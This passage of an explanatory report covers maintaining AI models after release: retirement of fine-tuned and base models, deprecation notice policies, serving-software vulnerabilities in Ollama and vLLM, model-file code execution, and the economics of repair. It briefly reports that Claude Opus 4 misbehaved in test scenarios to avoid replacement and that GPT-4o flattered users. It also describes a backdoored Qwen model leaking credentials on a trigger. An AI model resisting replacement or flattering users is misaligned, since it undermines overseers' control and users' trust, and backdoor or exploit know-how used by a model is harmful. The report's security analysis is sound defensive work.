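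| Provider | New training | Existing fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ends for all self-serve customers on 6 January 2027 | Run until the base retires |
| Amazon Bedrock | Ends when the base enters its notice period | Run until the base retires |
| Microsoft | Existing customers can continue for at least six months after the base retires | Run for a year after the base retires |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists several families of fine-tuned models, including those based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, for removal on 23 October 2026. The replacements it recommends are all base models, such as GPT-5.4 mini, that lack the customer's fine-tuning. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027, so a customer whose base model is retired after that will have to rely on prompts or switch providers.

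AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, sets a notice period of six months or 45 days, depending on the model. AWS tells customers to move before the end date because "migration will not happen automatically".

Microsoft allows more time for the OpenAI models it hosts. The base version of GPT-4.1 was due to retire on 14 October 2026, but fine-tuned versions can run until 14 October 2027. In February 2026 Microsoft planned to stop running fine-tuned GPT-4o models in March 2027, but by June it had moved the date to October. The extra time helps customers who need to rebuild, but in the meantime they are still using the old base, along with any faults it has.

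Google's policy is less clear. A month before a model retires, Google Cloud blocks new access to it for tuning, but its list of retirement dates gives no separate rule for models customers have already tuned. In *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, a question on Google's developer forum, Cristobal reported that a tuned model's expiry date matched its base model's discontinuation date, and asked whether customers would have to pay for tuning again each time a base model was retired. The reply said only that the model was still supported and that policies could change.

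Before it is retired, a fine-tuned closed model does not receive later fixes to the base model's weights, much like a pinned snapshot. Customers might not welcome automatic retraining, because they have tested one particular model and a replacement could behave differently. A provider could avoid that problem by preparing an updated version and letting the customer compare the two before switching.

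## Patching the software that loads and serves models

Derivatives, such as fine-tuned and compressed models, run on the same serving software as the original models. Faults in that software are mostly ordinary programming errors, so programmers can patch them without any training. A patch protects every model the software runs.

Somebody still has to install the new version on each machine. The provider of a closed model does this itself, and its customers may never learn that there was a vulnerability. With an open-weight model, the hosting company or self-hoster has to install it.

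### Model files that run code

A model's own files can be dangerous. Python, the language of most AI software, includes a format called pickle for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the program saved. Some instructions create a number or a list, but others can fetch a function by name and run it. Pickle needs these instructions to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs commands on the computer that loads the file.

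For years, PyTorch, the library behind most open-weight models, saved weights in files that can run code when loaded. An attacker can put a harmful instruction in such a file alongside genuine weights. When someone loads the model, the instruction might copy their passwords, and the model then works normally. Testing the model's answers would not prevent this, because the code runs before the model can answer anything.

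Files in the safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, contain no instructions for the loader to execute. Each file begins with a header that lists every table of weights, its dimensions, its number format and the position of its bytes. The rest of the file is the weights, which the loader copies into tables of the stated dimensions. Developers can convert an old pickle file to safetensors without changing the weights, so the conversion should not affect the model's answers.

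PyTorch also has a restricted loading mode, which accepts only the kinds of objects that weights normally need. It has been the default since version 2.6, released in January 2025, but programmers can turn it off.

Safetensors protects only against code hidden in the weights file, not against code in separate program files in the model's repository. No file format can prevent a backdoor in the weights, which means that someone trained the model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase.

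### What a signature proves

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list signed files among the defences against tampered models. To sign a file, the publisher calculates its hash and uses a private key to produce a signature from that hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key's holder signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. This is useful when a model reaches its user through a mirror site or a colleague's disk.

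A file with a valid signature can still be unsafe. A publisher, or anyone who steals the publisher's key, can sign a pickle file that contains harmful code. Users also need a reliable way to learn which public key belongs to which publisher.

The main limitation of signatures for maintenance is that they don't show whether a file is up to date. If DeepSeek had signed V3.1, the signature would have remained valid after Terminus came out. Someone could distribute an old version with a known fault, and it would pass the check. Some software update systems deal with this by also signing a dated list of current versions.

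A signature also covers only the files that the publisher signed. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* describes how attackers put cryptocurrency-mining code into two of the program files that download and load YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. The mining code would have run even if the weights had been signed and had passed a signature check.

### How widely projects use flagged models

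The same study tried to measure how far unsafe models spread, starting with the 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as of January 2026. Protect AI's scanner looks for code that runs when a file loads, unsafe operations that run when the model is used, and hidden changes to a model's structure that produce an attacker's chosen output.

A flag means that the scanner found signs of one of these hazards. It may be a false alarm, and even a real hazard may not be deliberate. An unflagged file may still be harmful, since other researchers have hidden harmful pickle code from scanners.

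The researchers then searched for the flagged models' names in four places:

| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 of the models, named in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 185 packages from repositories that name a flagged model |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 419, made from 136 of the models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 1,239 |

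These numbers measure possible exposure, not harm. The most-mentioned model, with 976 mentions, is a tiny one that Hugging Face publishes for testing software. Other mentions may be in code that nobody runs, or in programs that download a model without loading it. But the search missed models named only in private code and models whose names are assembled from parts, so the numbers are not an upper limit.

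A derivative does not necessarily inherit the hazard, because its maker may have saved it in another format. Only 43 of the 419 derivatives were themselves flagged. But one popular text classifier had 24 derivatives. Protect AI had not scanned most of them, and only four of the 24 had moved to safetensors.

The researchers also looked at how 1,156 Python files, excluding test files, used the flagged models. In 553 places, the code loaded a model in a way that matched its reported hazard and lacked the relevant safeguard. This is much stronger evidence of risk than a mention, although the researchers did not run the code. Some of these places may be safe because the count includes PyTorch calls that did not explicitly request restricted loading, which PyTorch 2.6 and later use by default.

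None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check of the file's hash or publisher, so such checks are probably uncommon in code. Because the method looked for common patterns, it could have missed a few careful projects. It also would not detect a company that inspects models before its programmers receive them.

Many AI libraries use the same few Hugging Face functions to download models, so a warning added to those functions could reach programmers who never visit the model's page.

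### A memory leak in Ollama

Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines, had a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit with a file containing no code. It reads models in GGUF, a format that, like safetensors, stores data instead of instructions, and each file records the size of its tables of weights. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), versions before 0.17.1 could accept a recorded size larger than the file.

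An attacker could exploit this by uploading a small file labeled as containing a large table. When Ollama converted the table to another number format, it read past the end of the data and copied whatever came next in the server's memory into a new model file. The attacker could then have Ollama send that file to their own server, and Ollama required no password for any of these steps. The copied memory might include API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations.

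Ollama fixed the hole with an ordinary check that compares the stated size with the actual data before converting it. Operators had to install version 0.17.1 to get the fix. In *Bleeding Llama* (2026), Cyera, the security company that found the hole, advised those who could not update immediately to block outside access to Ollama. It also told operators whose servers had been reachable from the internet to replace their keys and passwords, because an update cannot recover anything an attacker has already copied.

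Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, though some may already have had the new version and so not been vulnerable. Cyera sells data security products, so it has an interest in reporting a large number. It says Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default, but according to OSV, the default allows only local connections and many operators change it. Ollama's official container image accepts outside connections, which may explain the disagreement.

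Mondoo, another security company, reports that version 0.17.1, which contained the fix, came out on 24 February 2026. Its release notes described new features but didn't mention security. The vulnerability received its CVE identifier on 28 April, and the official US record, NVD's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), appeared on 4 May. In the 69 days between the release and that record, operators who read the notes had no particular reason to update, while anyone studying the code could find the fix.

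Keeping quiet avoids alerting attackers, but it protects users only if they install the update for some other reason.

Automatic updates would reach operators who don't read release notes, but an updater can have vulnerabilities too. Threatroad's *Bleeding Llama*, a newsletter article from May 2026, reports two in Ollama's updater for Windows. The finder disclosed them to Ollama in January, and they were still unpatched after the usual 90-day disclosure period.

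### Three updates to vLLM

vLLM needed several security updates in early 2026. Operators who installed one and then stopped would have missed the others:

| Fixed in version | Advisory published | What an attacker could do | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14.0 | January | Run code from a model's repository when the server started | Operators loading a repository that an attacker could alter |
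| 0.14.1 | February | Take control of a server by sending it a link to a malicious video | Operators serving a video model |
| 0.18.0 | March | Run a model's code even though the operator had forbidden it | Operators loading either of two types of model |

OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) covers the January vulnerability, which affected vLLM from version 0.10.1 onwards. vLLM loaded code from a model's repository without checking whether the operator had allowed it. According to the Nixpkgs Security Tracker, which covers NixOS packages, the code ran before the server handled any requests. A firewall that blocked strangers' requests would therefore not have stopped it. Besides updating, operators could best protect themselves by loading models only from repositories they had reason to trust.

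By contrast, an attacker could use the video hole against a server running a safe model. GCVE's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026) explains that an error message revealed where vLLM kept things in memory, and a fault in a video-processing library let the attacker overwrite some of that memory. vLLM requires no password by default, and the attack could work even if the operator had turned on API keys. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the hole 9.8 out of 10 for severity but notes that servers without a video model were unaffected.

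An operator therefore has to know which version of vLLM and which models each server runs. Hosts probably keep such records, but a self-hoster may have installed vLLM for a small project and forgotten about it.

Careful operators will want to test a new version of the serving software before installing it, as they would new weights, but their servers remain vulnerable during the tests. They can sometimes block the attack in the meantime, for instance by refusing video requests. They can also install the update at once and keep the old version in case something breaks.

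### Less time to install a fix

Once a fix is published, attackers can compare the code before and after the change, work out the fault and attack anyone who has not updated. Until recently this took considerable skill and time, which gave some protection to operators who were slow to update.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The model used fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published in its code but not yet delivered to users. Each attack took less than two days and cost about $1,000 in computing.

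One reason for caution is that Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including preparation. Attacks on the latest versions also needed a second security flaw, which Mozilla didn't know about at the time and has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

Even so, the result is bad news for operators of serving software. Anthropic, which did similar tests with its own models, describes Firefox as close to the best case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically. Many vLLM and Ollama servers must be updated manually. Their code is also public, and attacking them may be easier than attacking a browser, since exploiting the Ollama hole took only three requests.

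A simple calculation shows how much this matters to a slow operator. Suppose an operator installs updates every *T* days, fixes appear at random times in between, and attackers need *E* days to build an attack from a fix. If *T* is longer than *E*, the average time the operator is exposed after each fix is

$$\frac{(T-E)^2}{2T}$$

If *T* is shorter, the operator always updates in time. The table compares attackers who need 30 days with attackers who need two:

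| Operator updates | Average exposure if attackers need 30 days | Average exposure if attackers need 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0 days | 1.8 days |
| Every 30 days | 0 days | 13 days |
| Every 90 days | 20 days | 43 days |

Monthly updates are enough in the first case but leave the operator exposed for almost two weeks per fix in the second. Real attackers won't reach every server on the first day, and some vulnerabilities are not worth exploiting. But automated attacks can search the internet for outdated servers, so a small organisation cannot assume that its servers will go unnoticed.

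Ament and colleagues recommend keeping a fix secret until its release, which would give attackers less time. This is difficult for open-source projects, whose programmers often discuss changes in public. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a hole before the patch was public, with only a rough idea of what it was about.

The people who write the fixes are also short of time. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic's public record in June 2026 listed 1,596 vulnerabilities it had reported to 281 open-source projects. The projects had patched 97 of them. Some of the reports were presumably recent, so the low share doesn't necessarily mean neglect. But each fix competes with many others for attention, and operators have to wait until it is written.

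Closed models give some warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Operators could use this lag to set up automatic updates, require passwords and take servers off the public internet if outsiders don't need to reach them.

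Providers and large hosts can have staff ready to install an urgent patch at any hour, but their customers usually cannot check which version is running or how quickly staff patched it. A single unpatched server at a host could also expose many customers' conversations. Self-hosters can check their own versions and keep their servers on a private network, which removes much of the danger from attacks over the internet. Those who need a public server but cannot update it within days would probably be safer paying a competent host to run the model.

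## Withdrawing a model and ending support

An operator can install every update to the serving software and still be running a model whose faults nobody will fix. Retraining may cost more than the old model is worth, or the developer may have moved on to a successor. Developers usually shut down an old closed model at some point, but with an open-weight model they usually stop publishing fixes and the files keep working as before.

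Support can also end before access does. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes four stages. An active model is fully supported, while a legacy model gets no more updates but is still available to customers. A deprecated model has a replacement and normally a retirement date, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic does not change the weights behind an existing model ID, so active and legacy models are much the same in that respect.

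### How much notice customers get

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish rules for retiring models from their APIs, but the rules differ a good deal:

| Company | Stated minimum notice | Examples of actual notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, sometimes only about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 6 months; GPT-4.1: 3 months |
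| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.1: 61 days; Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Google | "Advance notice", with no number of days for stable models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 103 days; Veo 3 (video): 15 days |

On 14 October 2026 OpenAI told customers that it would shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027. The three months' notice for GPT-4.1 is half of what the rule requires. Facchini notes that OpenAI lists GPT-4.1 as generally available. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice when safety or compliance requires it, but it gave no such reason. At least one customer started a thread on OpenAI's forum whose title describes the shutdown as "without required notice".

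Facchini read the policy two weeks after the announcement, so the comparison assumes that the six-month rule already applied on 14 October. Mistral also gave three months instead of six for a version of its Large model. These were the only two cases in Facchini's study with a stated period to compare. But on OpenAI's own list, GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1 all got six months, so GPT-4.1 looks more like an exception than the usual practice.

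Anthropic has kept its promise of 60 days' notice in every retirement it lists, but it used to promise more. In about autumn 2024, Anthropic promised in *Model Deprecations* to give six months' notice for most models. It also promised to guarantee, at launch, that each model would stay available until a specific date at least a year away. Anthropic was selling Claude 3.5 Sonnet under those terms. It retired the model in October 2025, after the guaranteed date but with only 76 days' notice.

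Anthropic could shorten the period because it appears in the documentation, not the commercial terms. Customers who need a firm date would have to negotiate one. Even a contract might not help if a government intervenes. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 within hours of a government order.

Google promises the least. Its *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest date each model might be shut down and states that Google will announce the exact date later. On 1 June 2026, the list gave only "Coming soon" for Veo 2 and Veo 3. On 15 June, Google announced that it would shut both down on 30 June, which left customers two weeks to move a video product to another model.

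### When the old name still works

When a provider retires a model, it sometimes redirects users to another model instead of returning an error. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August 2026 and began redirecting its users to Gemini 3.8 Flash 56 days later. That day, it also redirected users of Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Redirecting requests from a withdrawn model to another one is probably better than an outage for a chatbot that answers casual questions. An error might be preferable for a company that tested its product with one particular model. The error stops the product, but somebody will investigate it. With a redirect, the product runs on a model the company has never tested, and the company may not find out until a customer complains.

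A customer's deadline also depends on who sells the model. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of Copilot, the company's coding assistant, 25 days' notice before GitHub removed the model on 1 June. OpenAI kept GPT-4.1 available through its own API for another seven months. A team using both products would have had two deadlines for replacing the same model.

### What customers have to test again

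OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost. This is much like testing any other update, except that the customer cannot keep the old version if the new one does worse.

Switching to a replacement model can break the customer's own code. Programs often set the temperature, a decoding parameter, to zero to make answers more repeatable. Claude Opus 4.5 accepts this setting, while Opus 5.5, the replacement Anthropic recommends, returns an error. The customer can fix this in a minute by deleting the setting, but then has to check whether the answers are still consistent enough for its purposes. Anthropic suggests controlling the model through the prompt instead, so the customer may also have to rewrite its prompts.

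A familiar fault is harder to notice when it takes another form. In Facchini's investment experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 and its successor, V4-Pro, both favoured founders from elite universities, but in different ways. V3.1 funded those founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and V4-Pro 33 points more often. Among funded founders, however, the average advantage for elite graduates fell from about €30,400 with V3.1 to €9,400 with V4-Pro.

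An investor who had audited V3.1 by looking at the amounts might have repeated that check on V4-Pro and concluded that the bias had shrunk, when overall it had more than doubled. Facchini tested the two models a year apart, so some of the difference may be due to changes in how hosts served them, but the investor would face the same problem either way. Customers should therefore test the whole decision again, not just the one measurement that mattered for the old model.

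A bank that needs 90 days to approve a new model but gets only 60 days' notice has to start a month before the notice arrives. Anthropic makes this possible by publishing a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, which is usually a year after the model's launch. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* confirms that it has deprecated most models around a year after release. A bank that builds on Claude should probably plan to repeat its approval every year, even if nothing is wrong with the model it uses.

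### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users who preferred the older model's tone were upset. Willison relays the point that people who already relied on the model for life advice could feel its sudden disappearance as a loss. OpenAI soon brought it back for paying subscribers. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman assured them they would get ample notice of any future retirement.

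On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused the company of breaking its promises. What counts as ample notice is debatable, but users had good reason to expect more than 15 days, which is a quarter of the minimum that Anthropic gives its API customers.

OpenAI (2026) justified withdrawing GPT-4o partly by low demand, since only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so the share who chose it must have been higher among people who had access.

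The retirement also addressed a fault in the model. OpenAI had rolled back the worst of GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but acknowledged that August that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports an argument that the campaign to save the model was evidence of the problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its removal.

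This argument is too broad, because people also campaign to keep products that serve them well. Users' attachment to the model cannot show by itself whether it was harming them, but it does show why a repair would have been difficult. The warmth these users wanted to keep was close to the behaviour OpenAI wanted to reduce, so they would probably have objected to a retrained GPT-4o too. OpenAI says it used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to let users adjust it. But Fortune reports that GPT-5.2 also has more guardrails meant to discourage the kind of relationship that some people had formed with GPT-4o and valued.

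OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. Its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business customers could use the model inside custom GPTs, their tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April. In the API, OpenAI ended the alias for ChatGPT's version of the model in February, but two dated snapshots were to remain until January 2027. A user with some technical skill could therefore have kept talking to a version of GPT-4o for another eleven months, though without the rest of ChatGPT.

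Users of other companies' models have had similar reactions. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a mock funeral that people in San Francisco held for Claude 3 Sonnet. One speaker there wondered whether everything about themselves was "downstream" of listening to the model. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, asks the company to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro online.

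Google has kept the main Gemini 2.5 models available longer than it had to. It had listed 16 October 2026 as their earliest retirement date, but in September it limited them to people who had already used them and said it would keep serving those people until further notice. This seems a reasonable compromise, because existing users keep the models they rely on and no new users come to depend on them.

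### What happens to the retired weights

A developer can shut down a model without deleting its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of those it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic gives several reasons for making retirement less final. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes misbehaved to avoid being replaced when it had no other options, and Anthropic hopes that less final retirement will reduce this risk. Its most speculative reason is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic interviews each model before retiring it and keeps the transcript, but does not promise to act on the model's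 answers.

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights does not give customers access to them. A researcher cannot rerun an experiment on Claude 3 Haiku unless Anthropic makes the model available again, which it hopes to do at some point.

Claude Opus 3 is the main exception so far. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and to API customers who apply, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not promised to do the same for other models.

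OpenAI's retirement policy does not cover what happens to a retired model's weights. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on the company's forum, an independent developer asks whether OpenAI will store GPT-4o's weights, even without public access, or permanently delete them. The developer was not asking for continued access, so a short statement from OpenAI would have answered the question.

Other users want developers to publish the weights of retired models. One forum thread contains a request for OpenAI to release its video model, Sora 2, before shutting it down. People could then keep using the model, but it would still have any fault that contributed to its retirement.

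### What deleting a repository does

A developer who regrets an open-weight release can delete the model's repository. New downloads under that name then fail, even for users who pinned a commit hash, because the hash only identifies a version within the repository. A service that downloads the model every time it starts will therefore break at its next restart.

Deleting an open-weight model's page does not remove existing copies and derivatives. It can make them harder to maintain, because it also removes the model card and the discussion page, where the developer could have posted a warning. If a model has a dangerous fault, it may be better to block new downloads and leave a notice explaining why.

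Withdrawing an open-weight model quickly may not stop it from spreading. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later, saying it had missed the toxicity testing required before release. By then people had downloaded the weights, and they uploaded copies to Hugging Face. The team could still have run the missing test, but not everyone with a copy would have learned of a bad result.

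In August 2024, the company Runway deleted the Hugging Face repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that had been public for almost two years. Runway gave no public reason, so if it deleted the model because of a fault, users did not learn what the fault was. Many programs loaded the model by its repository name and stopped working on new machines until someone pointed them to a copy. Copies were easy to find, and the deletion mostly inconvenienced people who had relied on the official address.

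In November 2025 Google removed its open-weight Gemma models from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but left them available through the API and for download. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google said it had never intended Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. The removal made casual visitors less likely to mistake Gemma for a reference work, but it did not correct the model. In April 2026 Google put a new generation, Gemma 4, on AI Studio.

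### When a host drops an open-weight model

Customers of a hosting service can lose access to an open-weight model even when its developer has not withdrawn it. Together AI removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its pay-per-request service on 14 May 2026, according to Facchini. Together AI says it gives two to three weeks' notice of such removals. DigitalOcean, another host, gives 14 days' notice and typically supports only the two or three most recent stable versions of a model.

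These periods are shorter than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, so a customer who rents an open-weight model may have less time to react than one who rents a closed model, but they also have more choices. When Together AI dropped V3.1, Replicate still offered it, and anyone with enough hardware could download it. The same weights may behave a little differently at another host, so the customer should test them, but switching hosts is a much smaller change than moving to V4.

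Facchini's experiment shows the difference. Of the four models in the 2025 audit, Google and Mistral retired one each, and Together AI dropped V3.1. A well-funded researcher with the V3.1 weights could still repeat that part of the audit in ten years, but nobody outside Google can repeat the part with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Support without an end date

When a developer retires a closed model, every customer has to stop using it. This is disruptive, but it means that nobody is still running a forgotten copy, with all its faults, five years later. People can run an open-weight model for as long as they want, so its faults can persist and new jailbreaks will keep working on it. Updates to the serving software may also eventually drop support for the model's architecture, and the operator would then have to choose between keeping the model and installing security fixes.

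Open-weight developers rarely say when their support ends, perhaps because they never promised any. Under the MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses, developers provide the model "as is" and have no obligation to repair it. Users have to guess whether a model is still supported. If its repository has had no new commit for a year, the model might need no correction, or its developer might have abandoned it.

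Ordinary open-source software offers a better example. Canonical provides five years of standard security updates for long-term versions of its Ubuntu operating system, so administrators know from the start when to plan a replacement. No prominent developer of open-weight models appears to offer anything comparable.

Closed providers do not promise to keep repairing older models either, although some allow longer access to them. OpenAI may arrange dedicated capacity for a customer who wants to keep a model after its shutdown date, and Google still serves Gemini 2.5 to existing users.

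A promise of long-term support for open weights could be modest. Correcting a template or a number format takes little work, so a developer could commit to doing that for three years without promising to retrain the weights. It could also name a date after which it will stop reading reports about the model. Operators who need the model for longer could then look for someone else to maintain it, which open weights make possible.

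## Who bears the cost of maintenance, and why they do or do not pay it

Even a modest promise of support costs a developer money. The developer of a closed model can recover that cost from its customers, but the developer of an open-weight model may have none. The people who run an open-weight model often have no contract with anyone who could repair it.

### Who does which part

With a closed model, the developer does nearly all the maintenance, sometimes with a cloud partner. Customers report faults and test their own products. With an open-weight model, four parties share the work:

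| Task | Developer | Host | Self-hoster | Maker of derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watches its own service, if it has one | Watches its customers' traffic | Watches its own use | Relies on users' reports |
| Repair | Retrains the model; corrects templates | Adds filters; corrects settings | Adds filters; may fine-tune | Carries the developer's fix over |
| Testing | Tests each checkpoint for general use | Tests it on its own servers | Tests it on its own tasks | Tests each derivative |
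| Roll-out | Publishes files and a notice | Installs the fix for all its customers | Installs it on its own machines | Publishes a new version |
| Support | Answers questions if it chooses to | Does what its contract promises | Helps its own users | Answers questions if it chooses to |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the same shift. An earlier framework relied on checking customers' identities, restricting what passes through an API and overseeing where the model runs. A developer can no longer do any of these once it releases the weights. The new framework therefore moves the work to training, before release, and to the "broader ecosystem". That ecosystem has no shared budget, so someone in it still has to decide to pay for the work.

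A company that runs the model itself is usually responsible for maintaining it. *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley's advice to businesses, lists what the company takes on: access controls, upkeep of the machines, monitoring, content safeguards, handling of vulnerabilities, and compliance with privacy and security rules. The company can pay a host to do much of this, but then it has to supervise the host.

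### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models. Scovetta (2026), who works on security at Microsoft, announced it for the company in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Help Net Security reports that, under the guidance, a system's risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, not only on whether its weights are open.

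Closed and open-weight models differ mainly in who supplies the safeguards. The provider of a closed model often includes guardrails and security monitoring, while an open-weight model often comes as files alone, and its provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable".

The guidance sorts the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias) and 30 more specific types. It asks enterprises to do several things that a closed provider would otherwise do at least in part:

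- Confirm where the model came from, using the publisher's signature, before testing how it behaves. If there is no signature, record the file's integrity as an open risk.
- Filter requests and moderate answers.
- Restrict who can use the model and how fast they can send requests.
- Keep people in a position to oversee it.
- Watch for new variants, changes to the repository, new kinds of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities.

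Checking where a model file came from comes first because testing its behavior may never reveal a hidden backdoor. The security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the model encountered the trigger inside a coding tool, it leaked the project's credentials. With a signature from Alibaba, users could detect that someone had altered the file.

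The guidance recommends filters and access limits because an enterprise can change them quickly. Retraining and redistributing weights may take longer than attackers need to exploit a new technique, and attackers can read the same warnings as defenders. A company could block a jailbreak's known wording the same day it learns of it, then replace the weights once a tested checkpoint is ready.

This is sound advice for protecting the company's own system, but it doesn't stop an attacker from running another copy without filters. It also requires staff and equipment that many organisations don't have. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* similarly argues that running advanced open models for defence takes processors and skills that most corporate security teams lack.

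Both companies have a commercial interest in guidance that treats openness as manageable and recommends that enterprises add more layers of protection. NVIDIA sells the processors that run open models and publishes its own Nemotron models. Microsoft has announced plans to sell pay-as-you-go access to Nemotron and to add NVIDIA's guardrail models, which detect harmful content and jailbreaks. This interest doesn't make the guidance wrong, and the warning about slow retraining fits how long fixes take to reach users. But a company with less to sell might have put more of the burden on whoever releases the model.

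The two companies have since paid for some shared work. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that on 1 December 2026 NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft and other partners. It combines the risk categories with tests and targeted further training, so a developer can find a weakness and measure whether a repair worked. The tools are on GitHub, so users don't have to build their own. The magazine also reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA would then control the site where most people download open models, and could improve the notices that tell them about fixes.

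### When a repair pays

Suppose a fix is worth *B* in total to everyone it helps, costs *C* to make, and the developer receives a share *s* of the benefit. A developer that looks only at its own accounts makes the fix if

$$sB > C$$

Society gains whenever *B* is greater than *C*. If *s* is small, many worthwhile repairs don't get made.

A closed provider bears a larger share of the losses from a fault in its model because some paying users will leave if the fault persists. Its reputation also suffers, since everyone knows whose model failed, and liability makes it pay for some of the harm.

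In this illustration with invented numbers, a fix costs $1 million and is worth $20 million to users and to people the faulty model might otherwise harm. The middle column is for a developer that publishes its weights and also hosts 40% of the model's use.

| What the developer gains from the fix | Closed provider | Open release, hosts 40% of use | Open release, no hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue it would have lost | $2 million | $0.8 million | $0 |
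| Liability it avoids | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | $0 |
| Reputation | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Total | $2.8 million | $1.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Makes the fix? | Yes | Yes | No |

The closed provider receives only 14% of the benefit of the fix, but that is enough to cover the cost. The open-weight developer that does no hosting receives 1.5%, so it doesn't fix the fault, even though the total benefit is twenty times the cost. With these numbers, an open-weight developer needs to host at least 28% of the model's use for its share of the benefit to cover the cost of the fix.

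The table assumes that whoever hosts a model is liable for it, which the law doesn't guarantee. It also treats the fix as a single purchase. Once a developer has repaired its own hosted service, publishing the corrected weights costs little extra, but it also gives the repair to rival hosts. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a mathematical model of competition between developers, describes a similar tradeoff. Greater openness attracts businesses that build on a model by making it cheaper to adapt, but it can also make competing models easier to use.

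Paying customers put less pressure on a provider when they can't easily leave. In the same economic model, a business gets better at adapting a developer's AI model with use, which gives it a reason to stay. The developer finds it harder to keep that customer if the experience carries over to another AI model. A bank that has spent a year tuning its prompts for one closed model may therefore put up with a fault that a new customer would not.

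Some of the cost falls on people who use neither open-weight nor closed models. If nobody repairs a model's safeguard against use in hacking, the owners of other software have to patch their products faster. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects AI to force the industry into a new way of working with software that will "clearly be expensive". He also argues that open models provide balance by helping defenders. Even if he is right, a developer deciding whether to retrain a safeguard doesn't pay the software owners' patching costs.

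### Why companies publish weights anyway

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and an open release lets others study and build on them. Companies that release open models usually have another reason to spend the money, and that reason affects which faults they fix.

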